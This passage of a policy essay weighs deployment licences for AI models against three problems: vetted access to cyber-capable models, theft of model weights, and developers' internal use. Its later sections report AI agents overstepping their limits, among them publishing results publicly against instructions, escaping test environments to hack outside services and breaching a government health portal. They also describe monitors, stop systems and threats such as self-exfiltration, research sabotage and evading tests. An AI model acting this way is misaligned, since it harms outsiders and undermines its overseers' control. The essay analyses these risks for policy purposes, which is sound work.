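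Biology has no such simple check, because a pathogen has no owner whose permission could be checked. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for who is a legitimate user and practices for verifying them. This vetting can confirm that an applicant works at a real laboratory, but not what they intend to do there.

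### Project Glasswing

The closest thing to a real trial of restricted deployment began on 7 April 2026 with Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Through this programme, Anthropic gave selected partners access to its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work, instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

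According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was available to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

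In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also joined (cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

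Like a deployment licence, Glasswing had a declared purpose and named users, but it put few technical limits on what partners could ask for. *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for the model, notes that software monitored the partners for misuse without blocking their requests. Blocking would have defeated the project's purpose, since a defender often has to show that a flaw is exploitable. Protection against misuse came mostly from Anthropic's choice of partners.

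By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners in the programme had identified more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 91% were real flaws and 62% were high or critical.

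Repairs were much slower. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by then. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it had probably missed some patches, but several maintainers said they lacked capacity, and some asked the company to slow down.

A few members of a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the programme, Bloomberg reported two weeks later. They had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped them get in, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the forum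 members had the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

No selected partner seems to have lied or passed on its access. The weakness was in the developer's supply chain, which partners could not have controlled even by following their own terms carefully. A regulator should therefore ask who can reach the model on the developer's side, including contractors, before relying on a list of approved users. Monitoring for cyberattacks would probably not have flagged these people either, because they reportedly were not attacking anything. Even so, access by a handful of curious outsiders exposed the model much less than a public release would have.

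### Vetted access after Glasswing

Anthropic has since opened a broader scheme. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, introduced in October 2026, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and attest that they have the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Glasswing's members move to the Specialized tier, where Anthropic reviews every new organisation in depth with the US government. Every tier includes the newer Mythos 5.1, and individuals may apply for the Defense tier, so independent researchers can now seek access to Mythos models that six months earlier was limited to about 50 selected organisations.

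The conditions are close to those of a licence for a declared deployment. An approved organisation may use the models on its own code, products and infrastructure. If it wants to do security work for customers, it must apply again for each service. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

- In a managed service, the organisation's own staff use the model, and customers receive only the finished work, such as a report or patched code.
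- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output.
- In an unconstrained product, customers may be able to do either.

So far, Anthropic accepts applications only for managed services. It may narrow or withdraw any approval, and by default it keeps usage data to monitor for abuse.

It is unclear whether this would have stopped the operators of the espionage campaign. The rule about an applicant's own systems excludes what they did, and a reviewer who knew the rule would have something definite to look for in the records. But the applicant describes its own work and attests to its own controls, and seven days is not long to identify a well-prepared front company. Anthropic says it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, but a front company would presumably not disclose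 such customers.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders tiered access, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, while the commercial version of GPT-6 Astra has restrictions meant to stop it from writing exploits. The model also refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

Under OpenAI's arrangement, someone who lies and fails the vetting can still buy access to Astra and try to jailbreak it, whereas the original Glasswing terms gave rejected applicants no access. But those terms also shut out most honest defenders, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. In June it released Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, as The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*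 (2026) reported.

### People who never apply

A criminal who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are published, on his own hardware has no account to ban and no declared context to check. A licensing law would make his deployment illegal, but that is unlikely to deter someone already planning an illegal attack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

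Open-weight models are close behind the leading closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder.

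A regulator has more influence over companies that host open-weight models for customers. Many people need these hosts because large models require expensive hardware. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, has published a proposal to extend safety obligations to them. Some people who would never have applied for a licence would then be using a host that needed one. The proposal would not cover people with their own hardware, hosts in countries without such a law, or anyone running a stolen copy of a closed model.

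In biology, a person may not need to download a dangerous tool. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify biological AI tools or build harmful ones themselves. If so, carefully vetting who may use an existing tool, as NTI proposes, would achieve less. A licence for a coding agent could also weaken a licence for a biological tool, even though neither application mentions the other.

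### Which replies answer which problem

Supporters of deployment licences can reply that narrow deployments expose less of a model's capability, that other people's defences can stop the harm later, or that only the risk beyond what open-weight models already pose should count.

| Reply | User of an approved service | Applicant who lies | Person who never applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow deployments expose less | Strong if users cannot put free text to the model | Partial: the lie gains only what the licence allows | No answer |
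| Defences can sit downstream | Partial: good for software, poor for biology | The same | The same, and the only protection left |
| Only added risk counts | Strong for models no better than open ones | The same | Accepts that the harm will happen |

Narrowing a deployment helps most when it limits what people can type and read. The invented hospital group's discharge assistant is narrow in most respects, but a doctor who can type corrections to a draft could also type a request for malicious code. FAR.AI's attacks were all ordinary messages to a model without tools, so removing tools would not have stopped them. Replacing the text box with a fixed form would help much more, as would rejecting any draft that contains material from outside the patient's record. Anthropic's managed services restrict access even further, because customers never reach the model.

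A narrow licence also gives applicants less to gain by lying. If the system can connect only to servers that the applicant has proved it owns, a spy who gets the licence can use the system to attack only those servers. But many customers want coding agents and general assistants, which are broad by design, and access to just one of these is enough for an attacker.

Downstream defences work regardless of who the attacker is or where he got the model. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on them against phishing, and a patched flaw is useless to an attacker whether he uses an open-weight model or a licensed service. Anthropic advises software companies to release patches faster, and network operators to install them sooner, require more than a password at login and keep thorough logs. Patching is still slow. In Glasswing, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and users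 then had to install the patches. No defence against a biological weapon is as quick, and the main downstream one is to make the materials hard to get.

The argument about added risk is sound in principle, because refusing a licence achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from a freely available model, but it depends on which models are used for comparison. When Anthropic objected to the suspension of Fable 5, it pointed out that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, which a government could also restrict. If each company may cite its competitors' models, no model will ever count as adding risk. Models with published weights are a better baseline because no authority can withdraw them.

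On that baseline, a regulator could approve deployments of older models fairly freely and concentrate on the newest, where restrictions give defenders time to prepare, though how much is uncertain. If the lag that AISI measured also held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A few months is enough to patch a lot of software if maintainers can keep up, but it is very little time to prepare for a new pathogen.

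## Theft of the model's weights

Restricting access to the newest models gives defenders time only while the developer keeps the weights to itself. If someone steals the weights, licensed hospitals and pharmacies are still bound by their licences, but the thief can run the same model without one.

A thief who copied the model behind the invented hospital group's discharge assistant would get it without the filters, logins, permissions and activity logs. The thief could then connect it to a browser, a payment account or a program that scans networks for weaknesses. The copy would still refuse some requests, because the developer trained refusals into the weights, but the thief could remove them by training the model further on examples in which it complies, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. The safety cases described earlier therefore assume that the weights stay secure.

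Theft is attractive because it avoids the high cost of training a model, and running one costs little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens for such a model. A thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights. A criminal without the hardware to run a large model could still sell or publish the weights.

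### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five levels of security for weights, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

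To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and seizing a building by force. The experts helped estimate how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A defence against bribery, for example, belongs to the lowest level at which the attackers could realistically bribe someone. Eight methods were probably feasible only for the state attackers at levels 4 and 5.

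The higher levels are less certain, because the experts agreed less about what states can do than about what weak attackers can do, and RAND expects states to have methods that outsiders don't know about. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to write detailed requirements for level 5, describes that level only as security that "could plausibly" stop the strongest attackers.

RAND also assumed that theft of leading models would be easier to notice because they take up terabytes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a thief could compress the weights before sending them out of a data centre, so size offers less protection than it seems to.

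### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully reached it, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). The companies' defences may therefore stop criminals but could fail against a capable government.

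*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. An outside assessor could miss some defences, but Anthropic had said in its own August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It excluded sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its safeguards. It added that no leading developer met the necessary standard.

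The exclusion of insiders is older than that report. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, designed to stop non-state attackers. That month, it also widened an exclusion in its policy to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two leading models had leaked by 2024: Meta's LLaMA, in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in 2024. Both seem to have leaked through people who had received a copy legitimately. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

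As far as anyone has said publicly, the break-ins reported in 2026 did not reach the weights. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that they did this in July by taking over two employees' accounts, and concludes that the companies should not develop more powerful models until they can keep states out. Getting from an employee account to the weights would take further work, but a state agency would have more time and money for it than Hacktron.

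The lack of a confirmed theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. AI companies seem to take the threat seriously, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

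A developer can stop unauthorised use of its model much more easily if the weights have not been stolen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. (This may be the same incident as the forum members' access to that model.) The route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody had taken the weights, and if they had, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

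### Mass querying and lost secrets

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. It opens many accounts, sends the model huge numbers of requests, and trains its own model on the answers. This is distillation, which an operator might also use to make a smaller model, but done without the developer's consent. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The companies also try to capture how the model reasons, as Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

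Training a new model on the original's answers can reproduce some of its abilities, though this takes computing power and skill. Locking up the weights doesn't prevent it, because the answers come through the developer's normal service. Deployment licences can help more with this kind of copying than with theft. A discharge assistant that only produces summaries teaches a competitor's model little beyond how to write summaries, and a licence could require identity checks and limits on the number of requests. A licence for a general assistant would give much less protection, since customers may ask it almost anything.

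The developer can also lose its training methods. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), these are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some can leak in a short conversation or through a glance at a screen. A thief with only the methods would still have to pay for a training run, but could reuse the methods for later models.

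A licence for the discharge assistant does not control what an engineer says about training methods in private conversation. A rule about the model would not help much either, because a training method is not a feature of any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would regulate the company instead, add that a law listing the most dangerous methods might reveal them to foreign governments.

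### Giving the hospital its own copy

In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Alex Engler (2022), then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, proposes that developers who sell models for high-risk uses, such as medicine, hiring or financial services, should have to give the deploying company the model itself, along with documentation about its data and training.

He argues that a customer has difficulty testing a model it can only reach over the internet. The developer charges by the amount of data, which discourages extensive testing, and the customer can't examine or alter the model's internal parts. With its own copy, the hospital group could test the finished product as often as it liked and remove parts it didn't need. It could then judge the system for itself, so the law could make it fully responsible instead of dividing duties between two companies. Lawmakers also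 wouldn't have to define "general-purpose", because the rule would apply to any pre-trained model in a high-risk use.

Running the model itself would let the hospital group freeze the version that the regulator had approved and keep patient records on its own machines. The AI company Hugging Face ran a model itself for a similar reason after a break-in. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure to investigate the attack, so none of the attacker's data or the login details it mentioned left the company.

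A hospital's IT department would learn little about the model from the billions of numbers in its weights, and the developer could share its documentation without sharing the weights. Having the weights would also let the hospital, or any employee who could reach the file, remove the model's refusals.

Engler admits that his proposal would probably make "proliferation harms" (misuse that results from models being widely available) "mildly worse". His examples, in November 2022, were deepfakes, harassment and disinformation. He thought that nothing done to the model could prevent such harms and that governments should tackle them in other ways, such as rules for online platforms. "Mildly" was reasonable for the models of that time but is much too weak for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its skill at exploiting software flaws.

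### Two hundred copies

Every transfer creates another place from which someone can steal the model. RAND lists exploiting extra, less secure copies as one of its 38 methods of attack. A short calculation with illustrative figures shows how quickly such copies add up.

Suppose 200 organisations each hold a copy, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 keep it safe is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%, so:

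*chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%*

| Arrangement | Chance of a leak within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| One host with a 5% yearly risk | 5% | 23% |
| 10 sites, each with a 0.5% yearly risk | 5% | 22% |
| 200 sites, each with a 0.5% yearly risk | 63% | 99% |

The single host is ten times as likely to leak the weights as any one site, but far less likely than the 200 sites together. To match the host, each site would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. The comparison also understates the risk of using 200 sites, because it leaves out the copy the developer would presumably keep. If that copy also had a 5% yearly risk, the total would rise to about 65%.

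Real sites would not be independent. If they all ran the same software, one flaw could expose many of them at once, and this clustering makes a year with no leaks more likely than the formula suggests. However, other factors raise the risk. The 0.5% figure is probably too optimistic for a hospital. RAND's starting assumption for an average technology company with only widely available defences is level 1, and a hospital would be unlikely to do much better. An attacker also needs only one leak and can choose the worst-defended site.

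A single host could meet most of Engler's aims if it ran a fixed version of the model for each licensed customer, allowed unlimited testing at no extra charge and supplied the documentation. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to the full weights, so the host can offer interfaces that make copying them difficult. But the customer couldn't examine the model's internals and would still have to send its data to the host. If the model were small and no more capable than those already public, the hospital could reasonably have its own copy, since a thief would gain almost nothing.

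### Security as a condition of the licence

Supporters of deployment licences could answer the theft objection by proposing that security be a condition of every licence. Where the applicant holds the weights, this condition would work much like any other. The regulator could inspect the hospital's servers and refuse the licence if they were not secure enough.

But most applicants rent their models, and neither the hospital group nor the pharmacy chain can protect a file on someone else's servers. The condition would have to be that an applicant may use a model only if its developer protects the weights to a stated level. The regulator would then inspect the developer once and apply the result to every customer. The right level would depend on what the model can do, because a thief gets the same file whether the licensed use was refilling prescriptions or writing discharge letters. The condition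 would in substance be a rule about the model, since the developer would have to meet it and it would be the same for every use.

If that rule were part of a deployment licence, a developer that wants to sell to hospitals would have a commercial reason to pass the inspection, even if it were based abroad. The developer could file its security evidence once for all its customers to refer to, as the FDA's discussion paper suggests for other confidential information about a model, which would limit the paperwork. The regulator could also ask where the weights came from, which would make it harder to use a stolen copy in a legitimate business.

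The condition would still be a weak protection against theft. It would not apply to a model that the developer had trained but not yet deployed, even though a thief could already copy it. Refusing a licence would not make the weights safer either. If the regulator required level 4 today, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would pass, so hospitals would lose access to their models while the weights stayed on the same servers. Requiring only level 3 would mean accepting defences that a capable state could probably get through.

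Better security also conflicts with deployment to some extent. Rosen suggests measures such as isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow development. RAND points out that customers normally need to reach a model online at any time, which limits how far a company can isolate it.

A duty placed directly on the developer would not have to work through its customers. Mehta quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a law that would count the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. The framework's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model as well as from deploying it. A duty on storage can apply as soon as the weights exist, whether or not anyone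 has applied for a licence.

### Weights that are already public

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public, since anyone can download another. Open-weight models are no longer necessarily weak. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as those of Mythos, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). Anthropic competes with the model's maker, but the timing fits the four-to-seven-month lag AISI had measured between open and closed models.

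A licence that required secure weights for every deployment would therefore ban hospitals from using any open-weight model, even on their own machines with no internet connection. Hospitals would lose a good way of protecting patient data, and criminals would still have the model. The regulator would have to exempt public weights from the condition.

The exemption would create a bad incentive, because a developer could avoid the cost of protecting its weights by publishing them. To prevent this, a government would need a separate rule on which models a developer may publish. RAND says this decision should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Somebody has to make that judgement about the model itself before publication, when there may be no deployment to license.

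## The developer's own use of the model

A developer can train and test a model, and its staff can use it for months, before any customer applies for a deployment licence. The internal-use objection is that the model can do serious harm in those months, so a rule that applies only from deployment comes too late. The invented hospital group's application covers one assistant on the wards of six hospitals. The AI company may have used the same model the previous spring to write code for the model's successor, and the hospitals' licence would not cover that use.

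### The case that METR and Apollo made in 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a powerful model just before release comes too late to prevent some of the harm it can do. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public merely because its developer holds or uses it. The model might be stolen, or employees might misuse it in secret. Agents running inside the company might also pursue goals that nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research, copying their own weights off the company's computers or persuading people to help them.

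METR still considers testing models before release necessary. It also wants companies to test earlier, at a minimum before staff use a model widely, and to monitor that use. It wants companies to publish how they make these decisions and to protect whistleblowers better. It points out that people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results.

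METR lists clinical trials among the ordinary tests before sale, but American drug law also regulates the trials themselves, which strengthens METR's argument. A company must apply to the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people in a trial, usually years before the drug goes on sale. A licensing system for products can therefore cover use before sale, if the law is written to include it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from Apollo Research, argues that the companies that build the most advanced systems will be the first to use them. It concentrates on two dangers. The first is that a company uses a misaligned model for AI research. A model that writes training code, selects data or grades other models can pass its faults on to its successor, and people may check the successor's work less because there is more of it. The second is that a few people inside a company gain enormous power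 from a model that nobody outside knows about. Among other measures, the paper recommends that companies write internal usage policies, which come close to a declared context for their own staff.

These arguments were mostly predictions when METR and Apollo published them. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence for the predictions about agents. There is much less evidence of misuse by employees or of a secret concentration of power, though outsiders would struggle to detect either.

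### OpenAI's incidents of 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A licence for customers' deployments can apply only to a released product, so the stage at which each case arose matters more than the number of cases. Several of the best-documented cases, including some from other months, arose before release.

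OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation of an unreleased model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods, and which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only on the company's Slack, but it published them on the coding site GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it. Publishing a faster training method did no obvious damage, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous method either.

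After this and other failures, OpenAI paused staff access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions, then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

The most serious case whose stage is clear also arose in testing. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune (2026) did not name. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. They were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so that testers could see the full extent of the models' abilities. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's research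 systems.

OpenAI responded by stopping its leading models from running on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward, so the model may take a great many actions before release.

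Testing can also go wrong outside the developer's premises. On 29 July, the security company Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in tests it was running on OpenAI's models. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them some. The fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real website.

In a later incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, the company reports in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

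In the case with the greatest political consequences, it is unclear whether the model was in training, under test or working for a customer. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A deployment licence could have limited which websites the agent could reach if it was working for a customer, but would not have applied during training or testing.

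These cases all come from OpenAI, which chose to publish them, so they are little evidence of whether it is more careless than its competitors. The known damage was modest. But the cases show that a model with no customers can affect outsiders, so a licensing law that covers only customers has a gap.

### The companies' own rules for each stage

OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, staff use and release, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment with no live internet access. Before and during staff use, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. At release, it adds safeguards against misuse by customers.

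Part of this approach already appears in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model whose abilities reach a "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level for cyberattacks, so it tightened security around the model's development and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This finding about the model's abilities changed the rules for OpenAI's own staff, which a licence tied to a customer's purpose could not have done.

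OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. Once they decide to intervene, a central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts the model's output within 35 seconds. Up to an hour could therefore pass before those 35 seconds, the best-known of these figures, begin. OpenAI has since removed that delay for one kind of failure by adding an automatic stop for when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

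Anthropic has built a similar system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person, according to Fortune (2026). The company has also moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems.

In November, Anthropic added two delays to its model development. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

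Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the fourteen-day wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance. The wait gives testers time to find a problem before the model helps to build its successor. But it covers only capabilities research, so staff could use the model for other work in the meantime. The wait is also an experiment, and a waiting period alone does not specify which test results would extend it.

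Nobody outside the companies can refuse permission under any of these rules. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders approve or reject them, with oversight from a committee of the board. Amodei wants legislation that includes risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators embedded in the companies and a speed limit. He has remarked that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a good argument for a law, because a company that delays voluntarily may lose much of its lead to one that does not.

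### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only.

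That option would protect the public from misuse by customers and stop customers' agents from running out of control, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A strict system of deployment licences could make internal-only use more attractive. Suppose a developer has a model that would be refused a licence for any deployment, but can use it without permission to speed up its own research. The developer loses revenue from customers but gains an advantage over competitors, who can't see what it is doing. If licences are harder to get, the strongest models might do more of their work where no licence applies, which is what worried Apollo.

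### A licence for AI research inside the company

Supporters of deployment licences can reasonably reply that a licence could treat the developer's staff as users and their work as a declared context. The law would have to count internal use as a deployment, and the developer would apply for a licence as the hospital group did. Stix and colleagues already class AI research as a high-stakes setting, so exempting it would be hard to defend.

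*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* groups the information developers should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. An application covering all four might look like the following example, in which the developer and figures are invented.

| Entry | What the developer declares | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Completes programming tasks that take an expert several days; may be able to attack well-defended systems | Results of tests run before staff get access |
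| Purpose | Write and run small experiments on training methods | Samples of the logs |
| Excluded uses | Choosing data, rewards or tests for the company's next model; changing monitoring software; work outside research, such as trading | Access settings and samples of the logs |
| Users | 300 named researchers | Login records |
| Environment | An isolated group of computers with no internet connection and local copies of papers and software | Inspection of the network; attacks by experts and by strong models |
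| Computing power | At most 2% of what the company uses for research | Records of the software that allocates it |
| Permissions | Read the group's code and propose changes; no access to the weights of any leading model, including its own | Access settings and failed attempts to get past them |
| Human involvement | Two researchers approve each change before it leaves the isolated computers | Approval records and deliberately planted faults |
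| Stopping | Output ends within 60 seconds of an order, and also if the stopping system fails | Unannounced drills |
| Governance | A manager outside the research group can withdraw access; an outside evaluator reads the logs | Interviews and past decisions |

The entries on the network, computing power, weights and stopping would matter most. Each one limits what the agent can do, whatever its goals, and an inspector can test the limit by trying to break it. OpenAI set a precedent for the stopping entry when it built its central system to end the models' output if that system goes down.

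A stated purpose would restrict the developer's own use much less. Even a specific-sounding purpose such as "experiments on training methods" covers most of what a dangerous agent would want to do in an AI company. A promise that the agent will not sabotage research would be almost useless as a bound, because sabotage can look like an ordinary mistake and some models can detect when someone is testing them.

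How well human approval works depends on how many changes there are to approve, even if it looks solid in the form. Suppose each of the 300 researchers runs ten agents and each agent proposes five changes a day, for a total of 15,000. If two people spend ten minutes each on every change, review takes 5,000 hours a day, but the researchers work only 2,400 hours in total. If each researcher could spare an hour a day, the group could properly review 900 changes. The declaration should therefore cap the number of changes, because otherwise reviewers will soon be approving code they haven't read.

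Even good bounds limit the effects of a research deployment less than they limit the hospital's, because the research is meant to produce ideas and code that the company will use elsewhere. The limit on computing power restricts the size of each experiment, but a small experiment may lead to a method that makes the next model much more capable. A flaw in the training code could also end up in every product built on that model, whereas a discharge summary affects one patient.

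Narrower research tasks are easier to bound. For example, an agent could rewrite a slow program to run faster while separate software checks that the new version gives the same results as the old one on many inputs. A regulator could readily license many such tasks but demand far more evidence before letting an agent choose what the next model learns.

OpenAI's experience suggests an objection to requiring all the evidence in advance. Its long-running model misbehaved in ways that its tests had missed, and OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If a licence required proof of safe behaviour before anyone used the model, staff could never do the careful, limited work that revealed the problem. A regulator could instead license use in stages, as drug regulators do with trials, starting with ten users under heavy monitoring and adding the other 290 after a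 few weeks without a serious failure. The bounds on the network and on stopping would still have to hold from the first day, since they do not depend on how the model behaves.

Developers also produce new versions constantly, so a separate application for each would be unworkable. One licence could cover every version whose test results stay below a stated level of ability. A version above that level, as Astra might have been in August, would need a new application before staff used it. The internal licence would therefore regulate the model itself as well as its use.

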